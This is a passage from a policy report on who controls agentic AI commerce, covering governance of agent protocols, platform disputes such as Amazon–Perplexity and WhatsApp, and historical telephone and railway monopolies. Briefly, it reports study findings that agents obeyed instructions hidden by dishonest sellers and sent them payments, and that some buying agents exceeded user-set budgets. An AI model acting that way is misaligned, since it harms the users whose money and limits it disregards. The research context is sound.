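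| Silver | $5,000–75,000, by number of employees | May join working groups and nominate people for committees |
| Associate (non-profits, universities, governments) | None | No vote |

The foundation also has a technical committee, which reviews proposals for new projects. Each Platinum member has one representative on it, according to *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026). The foundation had 305 members by October 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), so fewer than 3 per cent of them filled the whole committee. Nalley chairs the board and works for Amazon Web Services. A Shopify executive represents the Gold members, which by October 2026 also included Visa and Alibaba.

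This arrangement limits each of the eight, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete fiercely and none of them can outvote the others. Anthropic and OpenAI have also developed a common way for tools to show forms and charts inside a chat, so developers who use it can reach ChatGPT, Claude and other applications without writing separate code for each. But small shops have little say and shoppers have none, so the eight could agree on a rule that suits all of them and burdens everyone else.

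The board leaves the details of each protocol to the project's maintainers, who handle proposed changes. Some maintainers work for the companies with the most at stake. For example, one of MCP's core maintainers is on Anthropic's technical staff. Before A2A moved, *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance* let companies appoint and replace their own voting members on the project's steering committee. The committee was to choose a lasting arrangement 18 months after the project began.

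Anyone who dislikes a decision about an open-source protocol can copy the protocol and change it. But if Katz and Shapiro's model of network effects applies here, the new version will be of little use unless the popular agents and large shops adopt it too.

### Where control can remain when the standard is open

OpenAI released the Agentic Commerce Protocol under a licence that lets anyone use it for free. But a shop can follow the specification and still not appear in ChatGPT, because OpenAI decides which shops to accept into its programme. Google's protocol only requires shops to publish a file, but Google still chooses which of them its assistant recommends. PPC Land cites a scan of more than 3 million websites that found only 26 using Google's protocol four months after its launch.

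Directories are another place where control can build up. The Agent Name Service, which joined the Linux Foundation in late 2026, links each agent to its operator's internet domain. The operator proves that it controls the domain, then receives a certificate for the agent and an entry in a public log. When the agent contacts a shop, the shop can check that the entry exists and has not been revoked. It's FOSS's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation* notes that the service covers only the agent's identity and leaves the shop to decide what the agent may do.

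Such a register could protect Elena from impostors. But if most shops turned away unregistered agents, its operator could shut an agent out of much of the market by removing one entry. The service's steering committee starts with five seats, and people from GoDaddy, which sells domain names, hold three. The first election must be held within a year, and after that no company may hold half the seats or more. GoDaddy also has many competitors in selling domains, so its position may matter less than it first appears.

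Kapoor and colleagues want agents to carry credentials and to trade through clearinghouses, independent servers that would check transactions for fraud and collusion. They don't expect clearinghouses to become new platforms, because platforms bundle many functions and a clearinghouse would have only one. But a system with one function can still be a hub, as card networks show. They mainly pass on payments, yet a shop expelled from one may lose a large part of its sales. Several competing clearinghouses would reduce this risk, as long as shops accepted all of them.

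The application that people open by default may be the most important of these control points. Two travel agencies can run equally good MCP servers, yet ChatGPT might suggest only one of them when a user asks for a flight. The user could add the other by hand if the application allowed it, but most people probably wouldn't know it existed. Three companies hold over 84 per cent of the market for assistants, so a service that all three ignore would reach few people, even if the standard lets any assistant connect to it.

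### What ChatGPT and Gemini read before they answer

The French authority tested how two agents look for products. Its staff used AI to write 350 shopping requests, then reviewed them by hand. The requests covered electronics (100), household appliances (100), transport (100) and hotels (50). For the electronics and appliances, they added 200 follow-up questions asking for specific offers and prices from French retailers. Between 20 and 30 May 2026, they put all 550 questions to ChatGPT and Gemini, with web search switched on, and recorded which sites each agent consulted.

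ChatGPT also cites sources in its answers, so the authority could compare what it read with what it showed the user:

| Site | Consulted | Cited |
|---|---|---|
| **First requests (350)** | | |
| Reddit | 306 | 2 |
| Wikipedia | 112 | 7 |
| TechRadar | 80 | 27 |
| **Follow-up questions (200)** | | |
| Reddit | 171 | 0 |
| Darty | 68 | 52 |
| Fnac | 53 | 41 |
| Boulanger | 47 | 42 |

ChatGPT consulted the discussion site Reddit for most requests but almost never mentioned it, so a user who checks the citations learns little about what the agent read. This doesn't show that Reddit decided the answers, since an agent can open a page and ignore it. (The opinion gives Reddit's share of the follow-up questions as 49 per cent, which is 171 divided by 350, but 171 out of 200 questions is about 86 per cent.)

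Gemini drew on quite different sites. For first requests, it most often consulted YouTube (68 times) and the retailer Cdiscount (66). For follow-up questions, it consulted the price-comparison site Idealo 174 times out of 200. Elena's choice of agent could therefore affect which shops she hears about. Gemini's heavy use of Idealo also means that one intermediary may rely on another. For Gemini to find it, a shop may first need to rank well on a comparison site, which has its own rules and fees.

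The agents' searches may also favour some sellers without anyone intending it. ChatGPT often turned a French question into an English search, which led it to more English-language sources. It also cited only 42 different sites for 100 questions about transport, compared with 152 for 50 questions about hotels.

The authority says its results have no statistical significance. It used the agents' programming interfaces (APIs), and the ordinary apps may behave differently. Gemini's website, for example, seems to draw on more of Google's own services. The experiment recorded sources rather than the quality of the advice, so it doesn't show whether either agent found good washing machines at fair prices.

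### What happens when agents bargain

To judge agents' choices, researchers need to know which choice would have been best, and they can know this in a simulated market. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft let agents for 100 customers deal with agents for 300 businesses. The researchers had specified what each customer wanted, so they could calculate how much the purchases were worth to the customers, minus the price.

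The best models came close to the ideal result when the search tool found the right businesses for them, but they did much worse in larger markets with imperfect search. All the models tended to accept the first offer they received, so a fast reply had 10 to 30 times as much influence as a better product. In a real market with such agents, whoever controlled the order in which offers arrived could decide many sales, even without ranking the offers. When dishonest businesses hid instructions in their messages, GPT-4o sent them all its payments, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may not share their weaknesses.

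Agents can also differ in how well they bargain. Suppose Elena would pay up to $500 for a machine that the shop would sell for as little as $400. Two equally skilled agents might settle on $450, but if the shop has the better agent, the price might be $480. Elena would then pay $30 more, but that is still below her limit, and she may be pleased with the deal.

In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues had AI buyers and sellers haggle over 100 real products. Stronger models got better deals for the side they represented. Some buying agents also agreed to prices above the budget their user had set.

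Anthropic ran a similar test with real goods, called Project Deal, which TechCrunch reported in April 2026. It gave 69 employees $100 each, and agents bought and sold their belongings for them. The agents made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000. Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which some people had a weaker model. Those with the stronger model did better, and the others didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. The participants were volunteers from one company, and Anthropic benefits if people believe stronger models are worth having, because it charges more for them. Still, Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern with models from several developers.

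If this finding holds more widely, a shop that can afford the best model could gain a little on every sale to customers who use free models. A developer that supplied both sides would be in an even stronger position, because it could decide which customers get its best bargaining agent.

Simulated markets are useful for finding weaknesses in agents, but they leave out much of what gives companies power in real markets. In a real market, Elena can read reviews, return a faulty machine and avoid the shop next time, and shops can spend months learning how to exploit a popular agent. The market in Microsoft's experiment had no owner trying to profit from it. We can't learn from these experiments whether users would abandon an agent that served them badly, or how many agents would survive.

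The French authority also considered whether agents might learn to keep prices high together. Several companies raised this danger, particularly for markets with few different agents. The authority thought current agents had too little freedom to negotiate for this to be a realistic concern yet.

### When many agents share a model

Many agents with different names run on the same few models, so they may make the same mistakes. Suppose ten shopping agents each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a good shop. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject it is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten run on one model and always make the same mistake, the chance is 10 per cent. In both cases, an average of one agent in ten rejects the shop. But in the second case, a rejected shop loses all its customers who use these agents, and shoppers can't find it by switching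 from one of these agents to another.

Real models fall between these extremes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 models to test questions. In one set of results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among three wrong answers. Models from the same developer made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

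Part of this agreement may come from faulty tests. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer, and the test will count it as a shared error. Multiple-choice questions are also quite different from shopping, where an agent's instructions, search tool and memory of its user all affect what it recommends. The French experiment found that ChatGPT and Gemini consulted very different sites. Even so, the test results suggest that having several developers protects shops and shoppers less than the number of brands implies.

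### An agent that keeps its memory at home

OpenClaw, an open-source agent by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, lets users make several of the choices that Elena left to others. A program called the Gateway runs on the user's own computer, stores the agent's memory, and manages its connections to services such as email and calendars. When the user asks for a restaurant booking, the Gateway looks up their free evenings and dietary preferences and sends only the relevant details to an AI model. *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated* (FitzGerald, 2026) explains that the user can replace the model with a one-line command and keep the memory and connections where they are.

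This removes much of the usual difficulty of switching developers. It also makes it harder for one company to collect a full record of someone's life, because the user can rotate between developers or give sensitive tasks to a small model on their own machine. The memory files are ordinary text that people can read, correct and delete.

By May 2026 Xiaomi, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI had copied the idea with agents of their own, and Nvidia had built one on OpenClaw's software, with added security. Nvidia's version uses Nvidia's own models unless the user chooses another, so even an open design can favour its supplier by default. In July the French authority listed OpenClaw, along with products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as an example of agents that automate work on people's computers.

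OpenClaw's users take on work that a platform would otherwise do for them, especially security. Attackers have published add-ons that steal data, and have hidden instructions in emails and web pages to take over the agent. A large company can protect all its users at once, so many people may reasonably prefer a platform agent.

The project also shows how an incumbent can form close ties with an independent competitor without buying it. OpenAI hired Steinberger in February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenClaw would continue as an open-source project in a foundation, with OpenAI's support. Because the code is public, others could keep developing it if that support ended or came with unwelcome conditions.

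If Elena used OpenClaw, she could choose the model, keep her data and decide how the agent should compare washing machines. But she couldn't force a shop to admit the agent or a payment network to recognise it. FitzGerald doubts that projects like OpenClaw can be viable alternatives unless regulators make the largest platforms give them meaningful access.

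## What can a central operator do to those who depend on it?

A central operator can refuse to serve someone, change the terms of service, favour its own products and watch what its users do. Since 2025 several companies have used these powers over AI agents and the firms that build them. Governments have long used similar powers over banks, and those powers have begun to affect cloud services.

### Amazon against Perplexity and Muse

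In 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent that can log into a user's shopping accounts and place orders. Amazon had already told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. Amazon repeated this after the release, and in November 2025 sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

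Amazon argued publicly that applications that buy things for customers should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. It also said Comet made shopping worse for Amazon's customers, and the lawsuit alleged security risks. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to keep Comet out because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" to see Amazon's advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

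Much of the dispute concerned the user-agent string, a short piece of text that a browser sends to identify itself to a website. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would reveal the Assistant, because Amazon could then have blocked the Assistant automatically. A shop can't apply rules to agents it can't identify, but a competitor can easily exclude an agent that identifies itself.

In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction that temporarily barred the Assistant from Amazon's shop. As Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains, she found that an agent may break the law by entering an account against the website's wishes, even with the user's permission. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the injunction while it considered the case, and overturned it on 4 August.

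The hacking law at issue applies to whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) wrote for the court that when someone uses Perplexity's Assistant on Amazon's site, the user accesses Amazon, with the Assistant as a tool. The court reasoned that the browser on the user's own computer asks Amazon for the page. The Assistant sends screenshots of that page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never contact Amazon's servers. The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminally liable for helping Perplexity.

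The court limited its decision to these laws and the facts before it, and on 10 September it left the decision in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon has since amended its lawsuit. On 1 December a judge dismissed parts of it but allowed the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

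Perplexity won, but Judge Smith noted that Amazon could still regulate agents' access to its shop through the terms of service that its users accept. Amazon did so the following month, when it blocked Muse, a personal agent that Meta had just released in the United States. Amazon had first asked Meta to keep Muse off its site, but Meta refused, according to TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent*. Shoppers who sent Muse to the site then saw a message saying that unauthorised agents violated Amazon's conditions of use.

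More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse, a shopping bot, by October. Meta and Amazon have since held several rounds of talks about ending the blockade of Muse, but they had not reached an agreement by 25 November (Herrera, 2026, *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*).

### How good are the security reasons?

Amazon has some reason to be concerned. An agent inside a customer's account may see the customer's address and years of purchases, and some of this reaches another company's servers through screenshots. If the agent buys the wrong thing or falls for a scam, the customer may well complain to Amazon.

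But Amazon had little evidence that Comet was causing such harm. Perplexity said that it had dealt with the risks and that Amazon's expert could not fully reproduce them. Only one example in the expert's declaration involved a shopping website, and that site was not Amazon's. The court called this evidence weak but did not find that the Assistant was safe.

Amazon objected to Meta's Muse agent as an "undisclosed third party" moving through customers' accounts, and particularly to the possibility that it could read account pages and purchase histories (SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace*). Meta had said that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods (Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*). This restriction protects against theft but doesn't address Amazon's objection, because a purchase history can reveal an illness or a pregnancy.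 Meta is working on further safeguards to prevent such access.

A shop could reduce these risks without banning every outside agent. It could require agents to identify themselves, hide old orders from them and ask the customer to confirm each purchase. Amazon is developing an agent called Buy for Me that shops at other merchants' sites, according to an article on Mondaq. The company evidently thinks agents can buy safely when it runs them.

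Amazon also has a strong commercial reason to keep agents out. Herrera puts its advertising business at $68.6 billion, nearly 10 per cent of its yearly revenue, and an agent could bypass those adverts. People familiar with the talks told him that advertising and search results were two major points of negotiation. The security concerns may still be valid, but the advertising revenue gives Amazon less reason to look for a way to address them and let Muse in.

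Banks have a better case for caution, because an agent's mistake could empty someone's savings, which is much worse than a wrong purchase. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive said it would block outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts, and Citi and Bank of America have followed, according to The Journal. But a bank could let an agent read a balance and compare interest rates without letting it move money. The Journal's columnist, Steve Dempsey, asks why customers can let an accountant examine their finances but not software.

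### Suppliers that compete with their customers

Model developers can refuse access too, and they increasingly sell applications that compete with their customers' products. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) describes three cases involving Anthropic:

- In 2025 it cut off Windsurf, a start-up with a coding application built on Claude, when OpenAI was about to buy the company. Anthropic's chief science officer said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI. Anthropic was also expanding Claude Code, its own product for the same customers.
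- In August 2025 it ended OpenAI's access, saying that OpenAI had used Claude to test GPT-5 before its release.
- In January 2026 it blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through the code editor Cursor to help develop its own model.

OpenAI made a similar decision about Cursor. On 28 August 2026, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, it announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed doing so on 12 November. SpaceX also owns the developer of the Grok models, which compete with OpenAI's. Windsurf and Cursor both risked losing access to models because of who was buying them, even if they treated their suppliers as before.

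A developer can reasonably refuse to help a competitor build a rival model. If SpaceX could see how OpenAI's models answered thousands of programmers, it might learn something useful for training Grok. A contract could forbid Cursor from sharing that information, but OpenAI would find it hard to check whether Cursor complied. This reason for refusing is much weaker when a customer only sells an application and has no connection to a rival developer.

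The developers' terms don't always make that distinction. Google and OpenAI place restrictions on using their services to develop competing models. Anthropic's terms also forbid customers to "build a competing product or service" without its approval. Brookings argues that Anthropic could apply this rule to many of the companies that build on Claude, because it now sells tools for programmers, lawyers and financial firms. The three known cases, however, all involved a rival model developer.

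### How Meta restricted other assistants on WhatsApp

An operator can also set terms that shut out competitors. Until January 2026, people could use ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller AI assistants such as Luzia and Poke inside WhatsApp. These assistants connected through the WhatsApp Business API, which lets companies' software exchange messages with customers. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would ban general-purpose assistants from the API. The ban took effect on 15 January and left only Meta's own assistant on WhatsApp (The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of stifling competition*).

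Meta argued that the assistants strained its systems and didn't need WhatsApp to reach people. Kirkwood (2026) writes in *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU’s Competition Law* that OpenAI had reported 50 million ChatGPT users on WhatsApp. The connection was popular, but many of those people could easily open ChatGPT's own app. A smaller, little-known assistant probably depends more on being available where people already send messages.

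Competition authorities in Italy and Brazil secured exemptions for users in their countries. The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025 and told Meta in February that it planned to intervene before the investigation ended. In March, Meta offered to readmit the assistants for a fee. The Commission's preliminary view was that the fee would exclude them just as the ban had.

On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore the earlier conditions, including free access. Meta had five working days to comply, according to The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest, and Meta faces fines of up to 10 per cent of its annual revenue if it disobeys. Meta said it would appeal. It also complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get free use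 of a product that many European businesses pay for (Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*).

Meta's complaint about free access is reasonable, since carrying messages costs money and OpenAI can afford to pay. But this only justifies a fee that covers the cost, not one that keeps competitors out. Teresa Ribera, who heads the Commission's competition policy, called Meta's fee "not economically sustainable for competitors", though she gave no further details when she announced the order.

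The argument about technical strain is harder to assess from outside. Meta had handled this traffic until January, and the order did not require it to build anything new. It was also willing to readmit the assistants for a fee, which suggests its systems could cope, unless it expected the fee to drive most of them away. The Commission rejected the technical argument in its full decision, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

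The case was easier for the Commission because Meta had previously given the assistants access. Under European law, a dominant company that refuses access for the first time generally breaks the rules only if competitors cannot do without that access. Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?* explains that the standard can be lower when a company withdraws access it has already granted. This protects developers who have built a business on such access, but it could also discourage operators from opening their systems.

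### What operators can see

An operator that serves its own competitors can learn from their behaviour. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude on the grounds that OpenAI had used it to test an unreleased model, so Anthropic evidently knew something about what its customer was doing. A model developer might also notice that requests from a legal application are growing quickly and decide to build one itself. Contracts can limit how suppliers use what customers send them, but a supplier can see that a customer's business is growing without reading any of that material.

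Companies need to monitor their systems to detect fraud and attacks, so banning monitoring would be impractical. But customers usually can't check whether the security team's information reaches the people who plan new products.

### When a government controls the hub

A government can use a company's hub even if the company would rather stay out of politics. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs. They say a state that can direct those hubs can gather information from what passes through them (the "panopticon effect") and cut an opponent off (the "chokepoint effect").

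Suppose ten banks are all directly connected to each other. A government that wanted to see every message would have to monitor at least nine of them, because any two unmonitored banks could write to each other unseen. To isolate one bank, it would need the other nine to cooperate. If all messages instead go through one hub, the government can do both by giving orders to the organisation that runs it.

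Farrell and Newman argue that a state with a hub on its territory also needs laws and agencies that let it use the hub. They contrast finance, where the United States can both watch others and cut them off, with the internet, where it has gathered a great deal of information but has been less able to exclude others.

Their main financial example is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative owned by the banks that use it. SWIFT carries the standard messages banks use to tell one another to make payments, but it doesn't move the money itself. It serves more than 11,000 institutions worldwide. A bank without SWIFT can still send instructions in other ways, but these are slower and easier to get wrong, and other banks may not accept them.

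After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain payment records from SWIFT's American data centre. The public learned of this only in 2006. SWIFT later opened a centre in Switzerland so that it could store messages between European banks outside the United States. In 2010, the European Union and the United States agreed on conditions under which the Treasury could keep requesting data.

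In March 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks that were under European sanctions. EU law required this, but members of the US Congress had also pressed for it and proposed penalties against SWIFT. Most of the banks returned in 2016 after the nuclear agreement with Iran. When the United States left the agreement and restored its sanctions in 2018, SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks again, although the EU opposed the American policy. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU ordered SWIFT to disconnect several Russian banks.

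SWIFT's members own it and elect its board, so the banks were excluded without any company seeking to dominate the members. Shared ownership did not protect the excluded banks, because SWIFT had to obey European law and couldn't easily ignore the United States, where many of its most important members do business. The sanctions, which many people will think were justified, show that a government can turn a service designed to be neutral against some of its users.

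### Cloud and AI services under government pressure

A cloud provider can cut off services that a customer depends on, as Microsoft did to the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy in July 2025. The EU sanctioned Nayara, which Russia's Rosneft partly owns, on 18 July, and within days Microsoft suspended the refiner's email and other services. Nayara said it had paid for its licences, had lost access to its own data, and was not subject to any American or Indian law requiring the suspension. It moved its email to an Indian provider and went to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services by the end of the month.

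Microsoft, an American company, interrupted email service to Nayara, whose refinery was in India, because of European sanctions. As far as the public record shows, the EU had not ordered Microsoft to cut Nayara off, and Microsoft seems to have acted on its own reading of the sanctions. A company that fears a large fine may cut off more customers than the law requires, and those customers then have to persuade it to restore service.

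The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole. Both statements can be true if only Khan's account was affected, but they don't establish who decided to disconnect it.

Governments have also restricted AI models directly, usually to protect their own residents. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored access about a month later, after adding privacy information and age checks. Italy was regulating a foreign service within its own borders, not using control of a hub against another country, so this was not weaponized interdependence in Farrell and Newman's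 sense.

The United States has much more scope to use AI services in that way, because the five largest owners of AI computing capacity and the three leading providers of AI assistants are all American. How far it could go would depend on its laws and on what customers had arranged in advance. A foreign hospital that rents both the model and the machines could lose them on the same day, while one that has downloaded an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines could keep using it.

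### What limits these powers

A customer with a good substitute has much less to fear from a central operator. When Brookings published its analysis in March 2026, a coding company that lost access to Claude could switch to equally capable models from OpenAI or Google. Those two might also refuse to serve a competitor, but the company could still use Chinese open-weight models. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm a16z, estimated an 80 per cent chance that a start-up seeking the firm's money was using one. A large shop or a messaging service is harder to replace because so many sellers or friends already use it.

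Contracts could give customers time to prepare, for example by requiring long notice or help moving data. OpenAI's proposed date gave Cursor about 11 weeks, which may be enough to change models but not to repeat years of testing. Small customers can rarely negotiate these protections. In the disputes over Muse and WhatsApp, the operators used their own standard terms to justify excluding others.

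Courts and regulators can overrule an operator, but often only after a delay that benefits it. The assistants had been off WhatsApp in most of Europe for weeks before Meta offered to readmit them for a fee, and nearly five months passed between the ban and the Commission's order. That was fast for Europe, where ordinary investigations into whether a company has broken competition law take almost four years on average, according to a finding Kirkwood cites. A start-up may run out of money long before such an investigation ends.

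American law offers excluded companies less help. Brookings notes that, under a Supreme Court precedent, even a monopolist does not necessarily break the law by refusing to deal with a competitor. It considers new non-discrimination legislation unlikely for now. But Fiona Scott Morton, a Yale economist, told a Bloomberg columnist published in Mint that a dominant firm might act unlawfully if it tried to preserve its dominance against AI. Amazon's block on Muse could test that argument, although Meta would first have to show that Amazon dominates a market.

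Reputation can also restrain operators. A developer that cuts off one customer without warning gives all the others a reason to add a second supplier. This restraint is strongest when customers hear about the decision and can switch to another supplier. It is weaker when an operator excludes only its rivals, since a florist who uses WhatsApp to answer customers may not care that ChatGPT is no longer available there.

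Finally, operators need customers. Suppose 100 people use an agent to shop, and a shop makes $10 in profit from the goods each person buys, plus $5 from adverts if they visit the shop themselves. If the shop admits the agent, it earns $1,000. If it blocks the agent and ten people go elsewhere, it earns $15 from each of the other 90, or $1,350. If 40 leave, it earns only $900. With these invented figures, the shop earns more by blocking the agent as long as fewer than a third of these customers leave.

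A payment from the agent's developer can change the result. If ten customers would leave, the shop would gain by admitting the agent for any fee above $3.50 per shopper. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, seemed to mean something like this in November when he said that outside agents would have to offer a "fair exchange of value". The Journal reports that Meta can already send shoppers to Walmart, Best Buy and other retailers that have agreements with it. The more Muse users are content to shop at those retailers, the less Meta will have to pay Amazon.

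## What do earlier infrastructure monopolies show?

In the United States, telephone companies, railways, airlines and electricity groups have all run hubs that others could hardly avoid using. Courts, regulators and Congress tried a different remedy in each case. Several of these remedies took so long that the industry had changed before they had much effect.

### The telephone companies that refused to connect

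The Bell company had a legal monopoly on telephones in the United States until its second basic patent expired in 1894. It had concentrated on businesses in large cities, and Mueller's *Universal Service* (1997) reports that in 1884 it had exchanges, the centres that connect callers' lines, in only 52 of more than 7,000 towns with under 10,000 people. Independent companies moved into the places Bell had neglected and later into the cities, where they often promised to charge half Bell's prices.

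Most of the independents' networks didn't connect to Bell's. If two companies served a city, a customer of one couldn't call a customer of the other. About 13 per cent of users, mostly businesses, paid for both.

| Year | Telephones on Bell's network | Telephones on other networks | Bell network's share | Cities over 5,000 people with rival exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1894 | 266,000 | 15,000 | 95% | 2% |
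| 1897 | 415,000 | 100,000 | 81% | 23% |
| 1902 | 1,401,000 | 970,000 | 59% | 55% |
| 1904 | 2,399,000 | 1,348,000 | 64% | 60% |
| 1907 | 3,958,000 | 2,280,000 | 63% | 57% |

These figures come from Mueller, who had to estimate some of the early ones. They count independents that had connected to Bell's network as part of it. At the end of 1907, these independents had 830,000 telephones, and Bell itself owned only about half of the country's telephones.

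Small telephone companies at first wanted to connect to Bell's long-distance lines and city exchanges. In 1894 an independent company in Mt. Sterling, Kentucky, offered to build a line to the nearest Bell exchange so that its customers could call Lexington. Bell turned down such requests. But most independents soon opposed connection too, because they served farms and small towns that Bell's customers wanted to call.

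In 1907 a Bell manager used an example to explain the objection to connecting with competitors. If his exchange had 6,000 customers and a competitor's had 1,000, connecting them would let the competitor's customers reach seven times as many people, at no cost to the competitor. Katz and Shapiro later formalised this reasoning in their model of compatibility.

Mueller argues that the refusal to connect helped the telephone network spread. Each side could win customers by reaching people its rival did not, so both built lines as fast as they could. By 1920 the network reached nearly every settled part of the country.

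### Did connection open the market or close it?

Bell regained the lead partly by connecting to some of its competitors' allies. Many independents didn't compete with Bell directly because they served towns where it had no exchange. In October 1907 Bell greatly eased its terms for these companies, for example by no longer requiring them to use Bell telephones. The share of their telephones connected to Bell rose from 25 per cent at the start of 1907 to 89 per cent in 1914. Independents that competed with Bell in the cities lost their main advantage, exclusive access to the surrounding towns.

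By December 1913, AT&T, Bell's parent company, faced antitrust cases and calls for the government to take over its lines. That month, in the Kingsbury Commitment, it promised to sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, stop buying competing independents, and let independents use its long-distance lines.

The last promise achieved very little. It covered only calls between exchanges more than 50 miles apart, although 95 per cent of calls went a shorter distance. Independents had to pay an extra ten cents a call, and their customers could call Bell's customers but not the other way round. Mueller found no evidence that any sizable independent accepted these terms.

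The ban on purchases had more effect, but it didn't last. The government began to let Bell and the independents swap territories, which left each with a monopoly in some places. In 1917, 63 per cent of Kentucky's voters supported exempting telephone companies from the state's ban on mergers between competitors. Congress passed a similar national exemption in 1921. By the mid-1920s the competing networks were gone, and prices had usually risen when networks merged.

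Historians disagree about why Bell won. Gabel (1994), in *Competition in a Network Industry*, argues that AT&T regained its dominance through a predatory response to new competitors, and that regulation and imperfect capital markets made this strategy effective. Mueller thinks it mattered more that people wanted to reach everyone with one telephone and that officials preferred one regulated company to two unconnected ones.

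Some of Mueller's own evidence supports Gabel. Bell charged less than its costs in cities where it had competition and covered the losses with profits from places where it had none. But large independents had survived years of this in Buffalo, Los Angeles and Kansas City, and the government could have used antitrust law to keep them separate from Bell. Instead, some state regulators helped end competition. Ohio's commission stopped a new company from serving the village of New Washington, although the company offered lower prices and the village government supported it.

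Neither account shows whether requiring rivals to connect would have kept the market open, because officials rarely tried it between rivals in the same town. Courts in Indiana and California rejected such requirements, while Wisconsin's allowed them. After one such order, customers gradually left the Bell exchange until it closed. In Janesville, Wisconsin, both exchanges kept their customers for a time but later merged. Connection doesn't have to end in monopoly, since modern mobile networks all connect to one another and still compete, helped by rules that let customers keep their numbers when they switch networks.

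An operator that chooses whom to connect may be the greater danger to competitors. Bell connected companies that extended its reach and refused those that competed with it. Meta did much the same on WhatsApp when it let shops stay but banned rival AI assistants.

### Carterfone and the break-up of AT&T

AT&T also controlled what people could attach to its network. In the 1960s it tried to stop customers from using the Carterfone, a cradle that linked a telephone handset to a two-way radio so that someone on a ranch or an oil field could take a call. AT&T said outside equipment could damage the network. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the national regulator, ruled that AT&T could protect its network from harm but couldn't ban every device it hadn't supplied.

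AT&T then required customers to rent a protective adapter from the telephone company. The FCC took until the late 1970s to replace this requirement with technical standards that any manufacturer could meet. Makers of answering machines, fax machines and modems could then compete on much more equal terms.

Carterfone is an attractive model for shopping agents because Amazon also cites security as a reason for keeping them out, but technical standards alone would not be enough. Engineers can measure whether a device sends too much voltage down a phone line, but they have no comparable test to prove that an agent will never misuse a purchase history or fall for a scam.

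The government sued AT&T again in 1974, and the company agreed to a break-up in 1982 while still fighting the case. By then it served roughly four-fifths of American telephones. On 1 January 1984 it gave up its local networks, which became seven regional companies, but kept its long-distance business. The regional companies had to offer all long-distance companies equal connections. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90 per cent in 1984 to little more than half by 1995.

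The break-up was much less successful at opening the local networks. Jamison's *Competition in Networking* reports that soon afterwards, almost 99 per cent of long-distance companies' calls still passed through the established local companies. In 1996 Congress passed a law to open local service to competition, but more than two years later few competitors had entered.

Dominant companies eventually bought some of their challengers. The Consumer Federation of America's *Pragmatic, Progressive* (2020) describes a long-distance company and an internet provider that had argued strongly for open access. Dominant network owners later bought both, and the two companies changed their position. In 2005 one of the seven regional companies bought AT&T and took its name.

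### A shared railway crossing in St Louis

Twenty-four railways met at St Louis, on the Mississippi River, and about half of them ended on the opposite bank. Their freight could once cross by the Eads Bridge, the Wiggins company's ferries, or the Merchants' Bridge, which opened in 1890. Six railways and the financier Jay Gould set up the Terminal Railroad Association in 1889, and it gradually gained control of all three.

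Congress had tried to prevent this by barring shareholders of other bridge companies from owning shares in the Merchants' Bridge when it authorised the bridge. Congress later removed the restriction, and the Association took control of the bridge shortly afterwards.

Both bridges were open to every railway on equal terms, but trains could reach them only over connecting tracks, which the Association also came to own. An open AI standard has the same weakness if one company, such as OpenAI, still chooses which shops appear in its assistant.

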